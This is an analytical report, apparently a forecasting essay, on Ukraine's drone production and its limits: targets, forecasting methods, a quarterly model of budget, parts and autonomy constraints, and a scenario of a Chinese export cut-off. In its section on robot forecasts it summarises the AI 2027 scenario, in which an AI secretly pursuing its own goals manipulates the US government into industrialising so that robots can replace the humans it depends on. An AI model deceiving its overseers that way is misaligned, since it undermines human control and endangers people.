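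Even the original 10 million is uncertain. According to the Censor.net article, the then defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, told a meeting of Ukraine's partners that companies could make up to 20 million drones in 2026.

The latest estimate is higher than the official plan. On 27 November the soldier and former member of parliament Yehor Firsov said that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones this year, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones or interceptors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026). The procurement agency's contracts probably covered about 3.7 million FPV drones by October. For Firsov's figure to be right, other buyers would have had to order more than the agency did, but in 2025 they supplied only a fifth of the army's FPV drones. His figure is also close to the capacity of more than 8 million that the National Security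 and Defense Council of Ukraine gave in January, so it may be another capacity figure reported as output.

Ukraine's defence minister, Yevhen Khmara, told European ministers in November that the country planned to double drone deliveries in 2027 and was counting on the EU loan to help pay for them, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Україна планує подвоїти випуск дронів у 2027 році* (2026). His deputy had said in June that Ukraine could eventually make 20 million drones a year, and RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils ambitious plan to produce 20 million drones annually* (2026) names funding as the main constraint.

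### How much growth a target requires

The table divides each of four one-year targets by the rate of output when officials set it, to show how much growth they were asking for. For Ukraine in 2024, the table uses the December 2023 rate extended over a full year. For the other targets, it uses the previous year's total.

| Target | Growth required | Growth achieved | Share of target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
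| Ukrainian FPV drones, 2024 | 1.7-fold | 2 to 2.5-fold | 120 to 150% |
| American aircraft, 1942 | 2.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 80% |
| American aircraft, 1943 | 2.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 69% |
| Ukrainian FPV drones, 2025 | 3.75-fold | 2.5-fold | 67% |

Output grew 1.8- to 2.5-fold every time, regardless of the target. Zelensky's first promise was met largely because it required less growth than that. The 7 million goal for 2026 requires about 1.75-fold growth, just below the range. Reaching 10 million would require 2.5-fold growth, the top of the range, from an industry that is now much larger.

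The four cases are a small sample, and all come from countries at war that could expand existing production. The Pentagon's drone programme and its shell plants did far worse. Vladimir Putin set a more extreme target in September 2024, forecasting that Russia's army would receive roughly 1.4 million drones that year, about ten times as many as in 2023. No independent count of Russian deliveries exists to check the forecast against.

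### Testing the methods on 2025

Forecasters can extend a trend, start from announced capacity, or calculate how many drones the available parts allow. The table applies each method to Ukraine's 2025 total, a little over 4 million drones of all types.

| Method | Forecast for 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the growth of 2024 | 6 million | About 50% too high |
| Take the stated capacity of 8 million at face value | 8 million | About twice the outcome |
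| Take 55% of that capacity, as in 2024 | 4.4 million | About 10% too high |
| Divide 2024 battery imports by 12 to 24 cells per drone | 2.3 to 4.7 million | 40% too low to 15% too high |

Multiplying capacity by the previous year's rate of use gives the best result. But a forecaster would have needed some luck to choose the 8 million capacity estimate, which was one of several. The Kyiv School of Economics put 2025 capacity at up to 10 million, and 55 percent of that would have been 5.5 million. The rate of use also depends on how it is measured. According to Ukrainska Pravda's figures, Ukraine's arms industry used 45 percent of its stated capacity by value in 2024 and about 34 percent in 2025.

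Trend extrapolation needs several years of data from an industry that is no longer tiny. Output rose from 1,200 drones in 2022 to 800,000 in 2023, and repeating that growth would have given a forecast of more than 500 million for 2024. The method did much better once growth had settled down, and it has the advantage of using actual output. Repeating 2025's growth gives about 7.3 million for 2026, while the capacity method gives 5 to 5.5 million, so this year's total should help show which method is better.

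Counting parts gives a wide range because nobody knows the average number of cells per drone, and the import figures include batteries for other products. The method is better at warning of trouble where a new supplier has to build a plant. The managers of the Pentagon's drone programme, for example, warned of strain on parts makers months before deliveries fell behind. The method would also have improved the shell forecast. In early 2024, a forecaster who left out the Mesquite plant because it was untested would have expected 71,000 shell bodies a month instead of 100,000, though even that was far too high.

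### Forecasts of robot production

Forecasters who study advanced AI usually predict how many robots will be built, not how many drones. They expect much faster growth than any army has achieved, because in their scenarios AI does the engineering and robots do the factory work. Those factories could also make weapons.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is the best-known example. In one of its two endings, an AI that secretly does not share human goals persuades the US government to industrialise rapidly, so that robots can replace the people it depends on. Robot production in the scenario reaches a million a month by mid-2028. The supporting estimate is that the United States makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month.

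The historical comparison is American bomber production in the Second World War. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), a summary of a discussion of the scenario, says production rose from zero to one bomber an hour in three years. That matches Ford's Willow Run plant, but converted car factories built only a small share of America's wartime aircraft. The scenario also requires the change to happen in about a year, a third of the time Ford took.

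The forecast's main physical delay is the time needed to buy, ship and install machinery, but parts could be a bigger obstacle. If each robot needed 2 kilograms of magnets, as much as an electric car uses, building 12 million robots a year would take 24,000 tonnes. Factories outside China made only about 19,000 tonnes of magnets for all uses in 2024.

In *The industrial explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought expect AI to begin by directing human workers more efficiently, followed by robot factories that run without people, and eventually machines that build things at the scale of molecules. In their account, robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, more slowly than AI software, and robots take longer to build more robots than AI takes to improve AI. They therefore expect physical growth to start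 later than growth in AI and to be slower.

Growth in the number of robots then speeds up, because factories learn as they produce more. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the record of past industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If robots at first double every year, and the growth rate doubles after every doubling in numbers, they will be doubling weekly after about two years. If the growth rate takes five doublings in numbers to double, weekly doubling is about ten years away, and by then there would be a billion times as many robots as at the start. Limits on materials or energy would stop the growth long before it reached that point.

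Readers on the online forum LessWrong criticized the estimate in *The industrial explosion* from both sides. One suggested that past industries may be too slow a guide, because a superhuman AI would need less experience than human engineers to cut costs. Another argued that the energy involved would keep a solar-powered factory from copying itself as quickly as the note assumes. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling, and the limits that natural resources would set, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

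In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, physicist Damon Binder estimates how fast the economy could initially grow if machines did all the work. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. If $100 worth of machinery could make another $100 worth in a year, after paying for its materials and repairs, and its owners reinvested everything, the stock of machinery would double every year. Binder finds that physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now.

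Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth* argues that shortages of raw materials are not a hard barrier, which is consistent with the small tonnages that drones need. But a calculation for the whole economy assumes that all supplying industries grow together, so it can miss a shortage of something cheap and specialised. For example, a drone cannot fly without its magnets, which are worth about $4.

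Output of a single product has doubled in a year, as it did for Ukrainian drones and American aircraft. Those industries could draw workers, metal and machines from the rest of the economy or from abroad, but an economy doubling its total output has no such outside source.

*How fast could robot production scale up*, by the research institute Epoch AI, comes closest to the parts analysis that drone forecasters use. It finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average, with large differences between types. It compares robots with other products whose output grew quickly and concludes that robot output cannot grow much faster than current trends until new factories open.

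Epoch AI also checks the supply of components and finds that most would not limit production. The exception is high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Their supply caps output at roughly 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times current output, which implies that manufacturers now make about 17,000 a year. Output would reach the cap in about 15 years if it doubled every three years, or about five if it doubled every year. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* would be 24 times the cap, although some of them would be vehicles or factory machines that may not need these gears.

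Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the cap in response to demand. The cap matters little for small drones, whose motors turn the propellers directly, so forecasts for humanoid robots may overstate how much parts limit drone production. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine's army received nearly 15,000 ground robots in 2025, several times as many as in 2024. That growth is much faster than Epoch AI's average.

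None of these robot forecasts has come due yet, so their methods have no track record.

### The sceptics

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes the opposing view of sceptics, who think a shortage of computing power will slow AI, and the time needed to build factories and satisfy regulators will slow its effect on the economy. On this view, each delay prolongs the other, because a slower economy also builds chip factories more slowly, and change would take decades.

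*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to the prospect of very fast economic growth, including production bottlenecks and regulation. It finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but it advises against high confidence in such growth and lists physical bottlenecks among the open questions.

Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario in which businesses take years to adopt AI because they have to adapt it, review its security and train staff. Armies face similar delays. The head of the manufacturer Ukrainian Armor told Censor.net that a tender could take six to nine months, after which officials wanted delivery within one month. According to Ukrainska Pravda, the Ukrainian army's logistics command spent many months distributing the 3 million FPV drones of 2025, and some were unfit for combat, possibly because they had gone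 out of date in the meantime.

The sceptics' record on drones is mixed. According to TechRadar, Zelensky recalled that many people doubted his promise of a million drones, and they were wrong by a wide margin. People who expected factories and suppliers to slow the American programmes were right. Ukraine had bureaucracy too, but its drone makers did not need specialised plants like those that delayed the shells. For autonomous weapons, sceptics have so far been right about the share that have entered service, which is still around 1 percent by public counts.

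### Prediction markets and expert surveys

No well-known prediction market or expert survey seems to forecast how many autonomous weapons will be fielded. The big surveys of AI researchers cover when machines will reach certain abilities, and polls about autonomous weapons mostly measure whether people approve of them. The forecasts scored here come from officials and a few analysts, and many of the officials were asking for money or trying to impress an enemy.

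A useful market question needs a clear definition, source and date. One example is "Will Ukraine's defence ministry report that the army received more than 5 million FPV drones in 2026?", although the ministry could influence the answer. "How many autonomous weapons will Ukraine have in 2027?" would not work because Ukraine has no legal definition of the term and publishes no count.

For terminal guidance, forecasters could also bet on when Ukraine will have received all 50,000 Shrike drones in the German-funded order, since a government and two companies would know the answer. For weapons that choose their own targets, the closest thing to a public record is the wreckage that Ukrainian specialists examine. Forecasters could predict how many V2Us the specialists will report recovering by a certain date, but the answer would depend on where the drones crashed and which finds the specialists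 chose to publish.

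## A worked forecasting model

Three simple methods would have forecast between 2.3 million and 6 million drones for Ukraine's 2025 output, partly because each relies on a single limit. Extrapolating a trend leaves out the supply of parts, for example, and counting parts leaves out money. A forecaster can put all the limits into one small spreadsheet model that runs a quarter at a time and shows which limit applies.

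### Output in one quarter

Factories cannot make more drones than the ministry can pay for, more than they can assemble, or more than their scarcest part allows. Output is the smallest of these limits:

Q = min( B / c, K, (S + N) / a for each input )

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Money the ministry spends on drones in the quarter | $750 million |
| c | Cost of one drone | $500 |
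| K | Drones the factories could assemble if they had the parts and money | 2 million |
| S | Stock of an input at the start of the quarter | 1.2 million motors |
| N | New supply of that input during the quarter | 5.6 million motors |
| a | Amount of that input in one drone | 4 motors |
| Q | Drones made in the quarter | 1.5 million |

The money would buy 1.5 million drones, the factories could assemble 2 million, and the motor supply would be enough for 1.7 million. Money is therefore the binding constraint and limits output to 1.5 million.

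That rate comes to 6 million drones a year, the middle of the 5 to 7 million that officials and analysts expect Ukraine to make in 2026. That total may be too low, since *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) puts expected output of FPV drones alone at 6 to 7 million. The motor figures are invented.

Small changes in the inputs can change which constraint limits output. At the $400 that Chiu gives for one Ukrainian drone, the same budget would buy almost 1.9 million drones, but motors would limit output to 1.7 million. A forecaster who got the price wrong by $100 would misjudge both the number of drones and what limits it.

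The stock of each input carries over to the next quarter:

next S = S + N − a × Q

In the example, the factories use 6 million motors a quarter but receive only 5.6 million. They start with 1.2 million in stock, which covers the gap for three quarters and keeps output at 1.5 million. In the fourth quarter the stock is gone and output falls to 1.4 million. Production figures would therefore not show the shortage for the first nine months.

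Officials often estimate assembly capacity, K, on the assumption that parts will arrive. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) distinguishes nominal capacity from capacity that industry can expand, and notes that suppliers' export limits can make nominal capacity unreachable. In this model, K should cover only buildings, machines and workers, because other terms account for parts.

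### Autonomous output and fielded stock

The number of drones with autonomous functions depends on how many the army wants to equip and how many computing modules it can get:

A = min( s × Q, M )

Here s is the autonomy share the army would choose if modules were plentiful, and M is the number of modules available. Each autonomous drone needs one module. If the army wants guidance on 10 percent of 1.5 million drones, it needs 150,000 modules. With only 60,000, A is 60,000 and the actual share is 4 percent. Extra motors would raise Q but leave A unchanged.

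If the army wants only 1 percent, A is 15,000 and 45,000 modules go unused. A low autonomy share can mean either scarce modules or weak demand, and the forecaster cannot tell which from output figures alone. The forecaster should also run the equation separately for terminal guidance and for autonomous weapons in the strict sense, because the two may need different computers and commanders may accept one but not the other.

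If software runs on the electronics that every drone already carries, M drops out of the equation.

The fielded stock, F, is last quarter's stock minus losses, L, plus deliveries, D:

F = last F − L + D

Losses include drones that units launch, crash, find faulty or discard as out of date. Deliveries are lower than Q when drones wait in warehouses or fail inspection. The same equation works for autonomous drones if it uses their own losses and deliveries.

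In peacetime, when an army launches almost nothing, the equation gives the time a country needs to build a stock. *European Defence Readiness* (2025) estimates this time by dividing the target stock by the production rate and adding the production lead time. A country that wants 200,000 attack drones, makes 5,000 a month and needs six months to start production would take 46 months.

The result changes if drones go out of date. Suppose new jammers make 10 percent of the stock useless every quarter. At 15,000 drones a quarter, the stock levels off at 150,000, where losses equal deliveries, and the country never reaches its target. For cheap drones, the rate of obsolescence may matter as much as the production rate.

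### When fixed proportions suit

The output equation assumes that each drone needs a fixed amount of each input. This is a good assumption for weeks and months but a poor one for years.

Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, separate four periods after a supply shock.

| Period | Suppliers and prices | Workers | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
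| Short run | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Medium run | Flexible | Fixed | Fixed |
| Long run | Flexible | Flexible | Fixed |
| Very long run | Flexible | Flexible | Flexible |

In the short run, existing contracts keep scarce parts from going to the buyers who need them most, so everyone's production falls in proportion to the shortage. Later, prices rise and the parts go to their most valuable uses. Elliott and Jackson give the example of a 5 percent loss in the $500 billion market for integrated circuits. In the long run, the loss costs about $25 billion, the extra expense of making the chips. In the short run, it stops production of 5 percent of the goods that contain chips, worth about $250 billion.

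Measurements of real shocks support this pattern. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) reviews studies of the 2011 earthquake in Japan. One found that companies could hardly replace imported inputs with domestic ones in the short run. Another, which followed the effects for a year, estimated an elasticity of substitution of 1.2 between a company's individual suppliers, so companies could switch between them fairly easily. But switching suppliers is easier than doing without a part, so this estimate is a poor guide to what happens when a drone maker cannot find magnets anywhere.

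Economists often describe partial flexibility with a formula called a constant-elasticity production function. If g is the fraction of an input that remains, α its share of costs and σ the elasticity of substitution, then output as a fraction of its former level is:

( α × g^((σ − 1)/σ) + 1 − α )^(σ/(σ − 1))

Brookings applied this formula to German gas, with α at 1 percent. Magnets also make up roughly 1 percent of a drone's cost, at about $4 out of $500, but that small share does not by itself show that drone makers could easily cope with a magnet shortage. The table shows the formula's results for cuts of three sizes.

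| Elasticity | Output loss if 20% of the input disappears | If 50% disappears | If 90% disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 36% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1% | 8% |

A little flexibility nearly eliminates the effect of a small cut but barely reduces the effect of a 90 percent cut. China makes more than 90 percent of the strongest magnets, so the last column applies to the first months of a worldwide cut-off, unless drone makers can get more than their usual share of the remaining supply. They have a good chance of doing so in the medium run, since they need few magnets and can afford to bid high.

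Brookings also notes that a whole economy can substitute more easily than a single factory, and that substitution gets easier with time. A motor factory cannot make magnet motors without magnets, but an army can get more drones from the same magnets by replacing some four-motor quadcopters with small fixed-wing aircraft that have one or two motors, or it can use more artillery. A forecast for one factory should therefore assume less flexibility than a forecast for an army.

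### Replacement parts and falling costs

A forecaster could represent slow adjustment by starting with a low elasticity and raising it over time. Elliott and Jackson warn that a low elasticity alone does not capture the short run, because the formula still assumes that prices adjust and parts go where they are worth most. For a single product, stating the delay directly is simpler. The model then needs three more numbers for each scarce input: the delay before replacement supply arrives, the amount that arrives each quarter after that, and the extra cost of a drone that uses it. Once the delay has passed, the replacement supply adds to N, and c rises for the drones that contain it.

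The delay should include the time needed to reach consistent quality as well as construction time. Allan Evans, who runs the American company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the difficulty with motors is manufacturing at scale. A hobbyist can build one, but a supplier has to build 10,000 that are nearly identical, test them and keep the price down. The evidence on lead times suggests that a replacement battery supplier takes about six months and a new motor factory 18 months.

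Costs also fall as factories gain experience. *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) gives the standard formula, known as Wright's law:

c = c₀ × (X / X₀)^(log₂ b)

X is the total number of units made, X₀ is the total when the unit cost was c₀, and b is the progress ratio, the fraction of the unit cost that remains after each doubling of X. A common value for b is 0.8, though it varies widely by industry.

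Ukraine will have made about 13 million drones from 2023 to 2026 if this year's output is 6 million. Two more years at that rate would bring the total to 25 million, almost a doubling, and under the formula the cost of a drone would fall by 19 percent, from $500 to $405. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because a drone maker buys many parts from Chinese factories that already have far more experience. If only half of the $500 falls by 19 percent, a drone would cost about $450 and the same budget would buy a tenth more drones.

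Experience may not explain all of the fall in costs either. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, studied American military production in the Second World War, when demand depended mostly on the war and not on prices. They found that about half of the fall in costs came from growing experience and about half from technological progress that would have happened anyway. About half of the expected savings might therefore occur even if output did not grow.

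Whether a model forecasts costs from cumulative output or from a simple time trend rarely matters. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when output grows smoothly, cumulative output does too, so the two forecasts are similar. They differ when output suddenly collapses, but even then the effect on a drone's cost over two years would be perhaps $20, much less than the effect of losing cheap suppliers. Falling costs also raise output only when money is what limits production.

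### The estimate for Western-only parts

Oleksandr Yakovenko of the drone maker TAF told Kullab he estimated that, at worst, a complete switch to Western parts would make drones cost 60 percent more and cut output by about 60 percent. The output equation can separate the effect of price from the effect of missing supply.

In the example, the ministry's $750 million a quarter would buy 937,500 drones at $800 each instead of 1.5 million, a 37.5 percent loss from the higher price alone. A 60 percent loss would leave only 600,000 drones, so a shortage of Western parts probably accounts for the other 22.5 percentage points.

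If the available parts are enough for only 600,000 drones, those drones cost $480 million, and $270 million of the budget goes unspent. Lowering the price back to $500 would add no drones, so the loss cannot be split into 37.5 points from price and the rest from supply. More parts would raise output by up to 337,500 drones, at which point the higher price would begin to limit it. A government facing Yakovenko's numbers should spend its first extra money on getting more parts, for example by paying suppliers to expand, because a larger drone budget would not buy any more drones.

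The unspent money could also push prices up. If drone makers spent the whole budget outbidding other buyers for parts, and supply still did not grow, each of the 600,000 drones would cost $1,250. That is 2.5 times the original price, a much larger rise than the estimated 60 percent. A 60 percent cost rise and a 60 percent output loss are consistent only if the money can be spent elsewhere or suppliers charge less than buyers could pay.

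The cost estimate seems reasonable. Kullab reports that Chinese companies can make some electronics for roughly half what they cost in Ukraine. If a $500 drone contains $250 of Chinese parts and the replacements cost twice as much, the drone would cost 50 percent more. Yakovenko's production estimate is harder to check. He gave both numbers as upper limits, and he may have meant only that the two effects would be large.

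### The thermal sensor gap

Suppose again that Ukraine could buy a third of the thermal sensors Europe makes, or 50,000 a quarter. A forecaster who listed a sensor as a part of every drone would conclude from the output equation that Ukraine could make only 50,000 drones.

Only drones that fly at night need a thermal sensor, so the model needs two products, night drones and day drones, instead of treating the sensor as essential to all drones. *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), a study of how Britain could restart its economy after lockdown, makes a similar distinction between critical and non-critical inputs in each industry. Only a shortage of a critical input stops production in that industry.

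Suppose the ministry wants 200,000 night drones a quarter at $1,000 each and spends the rest of its $750 million quarterly budget on day drones at $500 each. It gets 1.3 million drones in all. Then China stops selling thermal sensors, and Ukrainian companies have 150,000 left in stock.

| | Night drones | Day drones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut and in the first quarter after it | 200,000 | 1.1 million | 1.3 million |
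| Each later quarter | 50,000 | 1.4 million | 1.45 million |

The number of night drones falls by 75 percent, but the total rises by 12 percent because the ministry spends the money it saves on cheaper day drones. The total can rise this much only if factories have enough motors and other parts.

Autonomous weapons that search for targets in the dark would face the lower ceiling. If a tenth of night drones could do this, the maximum would fall from 20,000 a quarter to 5,000, even with plentiful computers. Commanders could avoid part of this drop by fitting the scarce sensors to autonomous drones first.

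### A two-year cut-off

The third example assumes that China stops all exports of drone parts for two years. China has never done this, so the forecast depends more on the assumptions than on the arithmetic.

The model treats motors, sensors, cells and electronics as one set of parts per drone. The ministry wants 1.5 million drones a quarter and no more, so without a cut-off it would get 12 million in two years. It budgets $750 million a quarter for drones, and any unspent money goes to other weapons. Drones made from old stock cost $500 each. The table gives three values for each assumption, and "low" is the one that would produce the fewest drones.

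| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts in stock when the cut-off starts | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
| Parts that still arrive, as a share of normal need | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Wait before new suppliers deliver | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Parts from new suppliers after that, as a share of normal need | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| Extra cost of a drone with non-Chinese parts | 100% | 60% | 30% |
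| Quarterly budget | 25% less | $750 million | 50% more |

The parts that still arrive come from existing makers outside China and from smugglers and resellers with old stock. The middle value of 25 percent is below the 40 percent implied by Yakovenko's estimate because carmakers and electronics companies would compete for the same parts in a worldwide cut-off. The high value allows for leaks like those that weakened China's rare-earth restrictions after 2010. The delays range from the time Skydio expected to need for new batteries to the time Ukraine's Motor-G took to develop its motors.

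With the middle values, output develops as follows.

| Quarter | Drones the parts allow | Drones the money would buy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 million | 1.31 million | 1.31 million |
| 2 | 0.44 million | 0.94 million | 0.44 million |
| 3 and 4, each | 0.38 million | 0.94 million | 0.38 million |
| 5 to 8, each | At least 1.13 million | 0.94 million | 0.94 million |

Ukraine would make 2.5 million drones in the first year, 58 percent fewer than planned, and 3.75 million in the second. The total of about 6.3 million is slightly more than half of what it would make without the cut-off.

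Parts limit output for most of the first year, and the higher price limits it once new suppliers deliver. The loss then settles at 37.5 percent, as in the budget calculation for Western parts. If the ministry saved its unspent money from the first year, it could buy all the drones that the parts allowed in the second year, and the two-year total would rise to 7 million.

The cut-off would affect units later than factories. If units held 500,000 drones at the start and launched 1.5 million a quarter, they would have about 310,000 left after three months and run out during the second quarter. After that, they could launch drones only as fast as new ones arrived, at about a quarter of their former rate.

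The number of guided drones might hardly fall. Suppose a supplier outside China provides 25,000 terminal-guidance modules every quarter. Guided drones would rise from 1.7 percent of output before the cut-off to 6.7 percent in the third quarter, because total output would fall while the number of guided drones stayed the same. A forecaster who watched only the autonomy share would see rapid progress. Some of the rise could last, because an army short of drones has a stronger reason to pay for better accuracy.

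### Which assumption matters most

To test each assumption, the table changes one to its low or high value and keeps the others in the middle.

| Assumption changed | Two-year output at its low value | At its high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that still arrive | 5.2 million | 7.8 million | 2.6 million |
| Wait for new suppliers | 5.1 million | 7.4 million | 2.3 million |
| Budget | 5.3 million | 7.0 million | 1.7 million |
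| Starting stock | 5.8 million | 7.3 million | 1.5 million |
| Extra cost | 5.5 million | 7.0 million | 1.5 million |
| Parts from new suppliers | 5.2 million | 6.3 million | 1.1 million |

The share of parts that still arrive affects the result most, followed by the wait for new suppliers. Raising the supply of parts from new suppliers above the middle value would add nothing, because money is already the limit by then. A larger budget would also add nothing for most of the first year, when there are too few parts to spend it on.

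The ranking depends on how wide the forecaster makes each range. If the share of parts that still arrive ranged only from 15 to 35 percent, it would change the total by 1.2 million, and the wait for new suppliers would rank first. Research on leakage and on existing non-Chinese production would therefore improve the forecast more than better estimates of magnet weights.

Changing one assumption at a time also understates the uncertainty. Ukraine makes 2.3 million drones in two years if all six values are low, and the full 12 million, at a higher cost, if all six are high. The six are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction by chance, but some would change together. For example, a war over Taiwan could reduce leakage, lengthen delays and raise prices at once.

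In the middle case, whether the cut-off happens changes the forecast by 5.75 million drones, more than twice the effect of any of the six assumptions. A forecaster who gave the cut-off a 14 percent chance and took the weighted average of the two outcomes would predict 11.2 million drones, which may be useful for a budget but matches neither outcome.

### Signs that should change a forecast

Each term in the model corresponds to something outsiders can observe. The most useful signs show which constraint limits production, because that constraint determines whether more money, parts or modules would raise output.

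| What to watch | What it would suggest | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts keep growing much faster than deliveries | Parts or assembly limit output | Lower N or K |
| Deliveries rise soon after new money arrives | Money was the limit | Use B / c |
| A part's price jumps and stays high | A real shortage of that part | Lower N, raise c |
| Stocks of parts fall while output holds steady | A shortage not yet visible in output | Lower output in later quarters |
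| Makers outside China pass tests and deliver on time | Substitution is working | Shorten the delay |
| Unsold guidance modules | Weak demand for guidance | Lower s and keep M |
| Guidance becomes a requirement in state contracts | Higher demand | Raise s, then check M |

Powers's figures for 2026 already show contracts growing faster than deliveries at Ukraine's procurement agency. Orders normally come before deliveries, so the gap does not prove there is a bottleneck. If deliveries have not caught up by mid-2027, a shortage of parts or assembly capacity would be the more likely explanation, although slow payment could have the same effect.

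European Union funding is a cleaner test of whether money limits production. The EU paid Ukraine €1.2 billion for drones and missiles on 7 October, according to Powers, and much of the year's defence support was still unused. If large payments reach manufacturers and output does not rise within two or three quarters, the forecaster should stop treating the budget as the binding constraint.

Prices may show whether an input limits production only after a delay. Brookings points out that when a shortage of an input greatly reduces output, that input's share of total spending should rise sharply. If magnets still cost about $4 per drone six months after a restriction, they are probably not what limits production. In the first weeks, however, existing contracts can hold prices steady while parts fail to arrive, so reports of missed deliveries are a better early sign.

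Two pauses in China's export controls were due to end in November 2026, but China extended both by two months, according to Business Standard and Xinhua. The pause in its broad October 2025 controls now ends on 10 January 2027, and the pause in its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States ends on 27 January 2027. Further extensions would barely change the forecast. If the controls take effect, the forecaster should raise the probability of a wider cut-off and check whether resellers in third countries still receive parts. Licence refusals for buyers in many countries at once would be much stronger evidence of a wider cut-off than new rules alone.

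EU exemptions for Chinese drone parts help show whether substitutes are ready. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026) reported analysts' view that the exemption highlighted how deeply China is embedded in the supply chain. If the Commission keeps granting such exemptions, substitutes are still not ready in the quantities Ukraine needs. A refusal would be stronger evidence that they are ready if Ukrainian factories then kept up their output.

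The Pentagon's second round, with deliveries due between December and February, will test the delay in the model. If companies that bought motors and batteries assembled outside China deliver on schedule, that would justify a shorter delay for those parts. It would be weaker evidence about magnets, which the rules do not cover until the next round.

For autonomous drones, a forecaster should first watch the 50,000 Shrikes that Germany has paid for. If they arrive quickly and units ask for more, both s and M should rise. Powers also reports a British deal with Kyiv for battlefield data to develop swarms of AI drones, which could improve the software without changing the factories. The forecast would change most if investigators recovered a cheap drone that had found its own target using only an ordinary flight computer. Modules would then no longer cap the number of autonomous weapons, and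 the forecast would instead depend on how many drones the army could make and how many of them its commanders would allow to choose targets.
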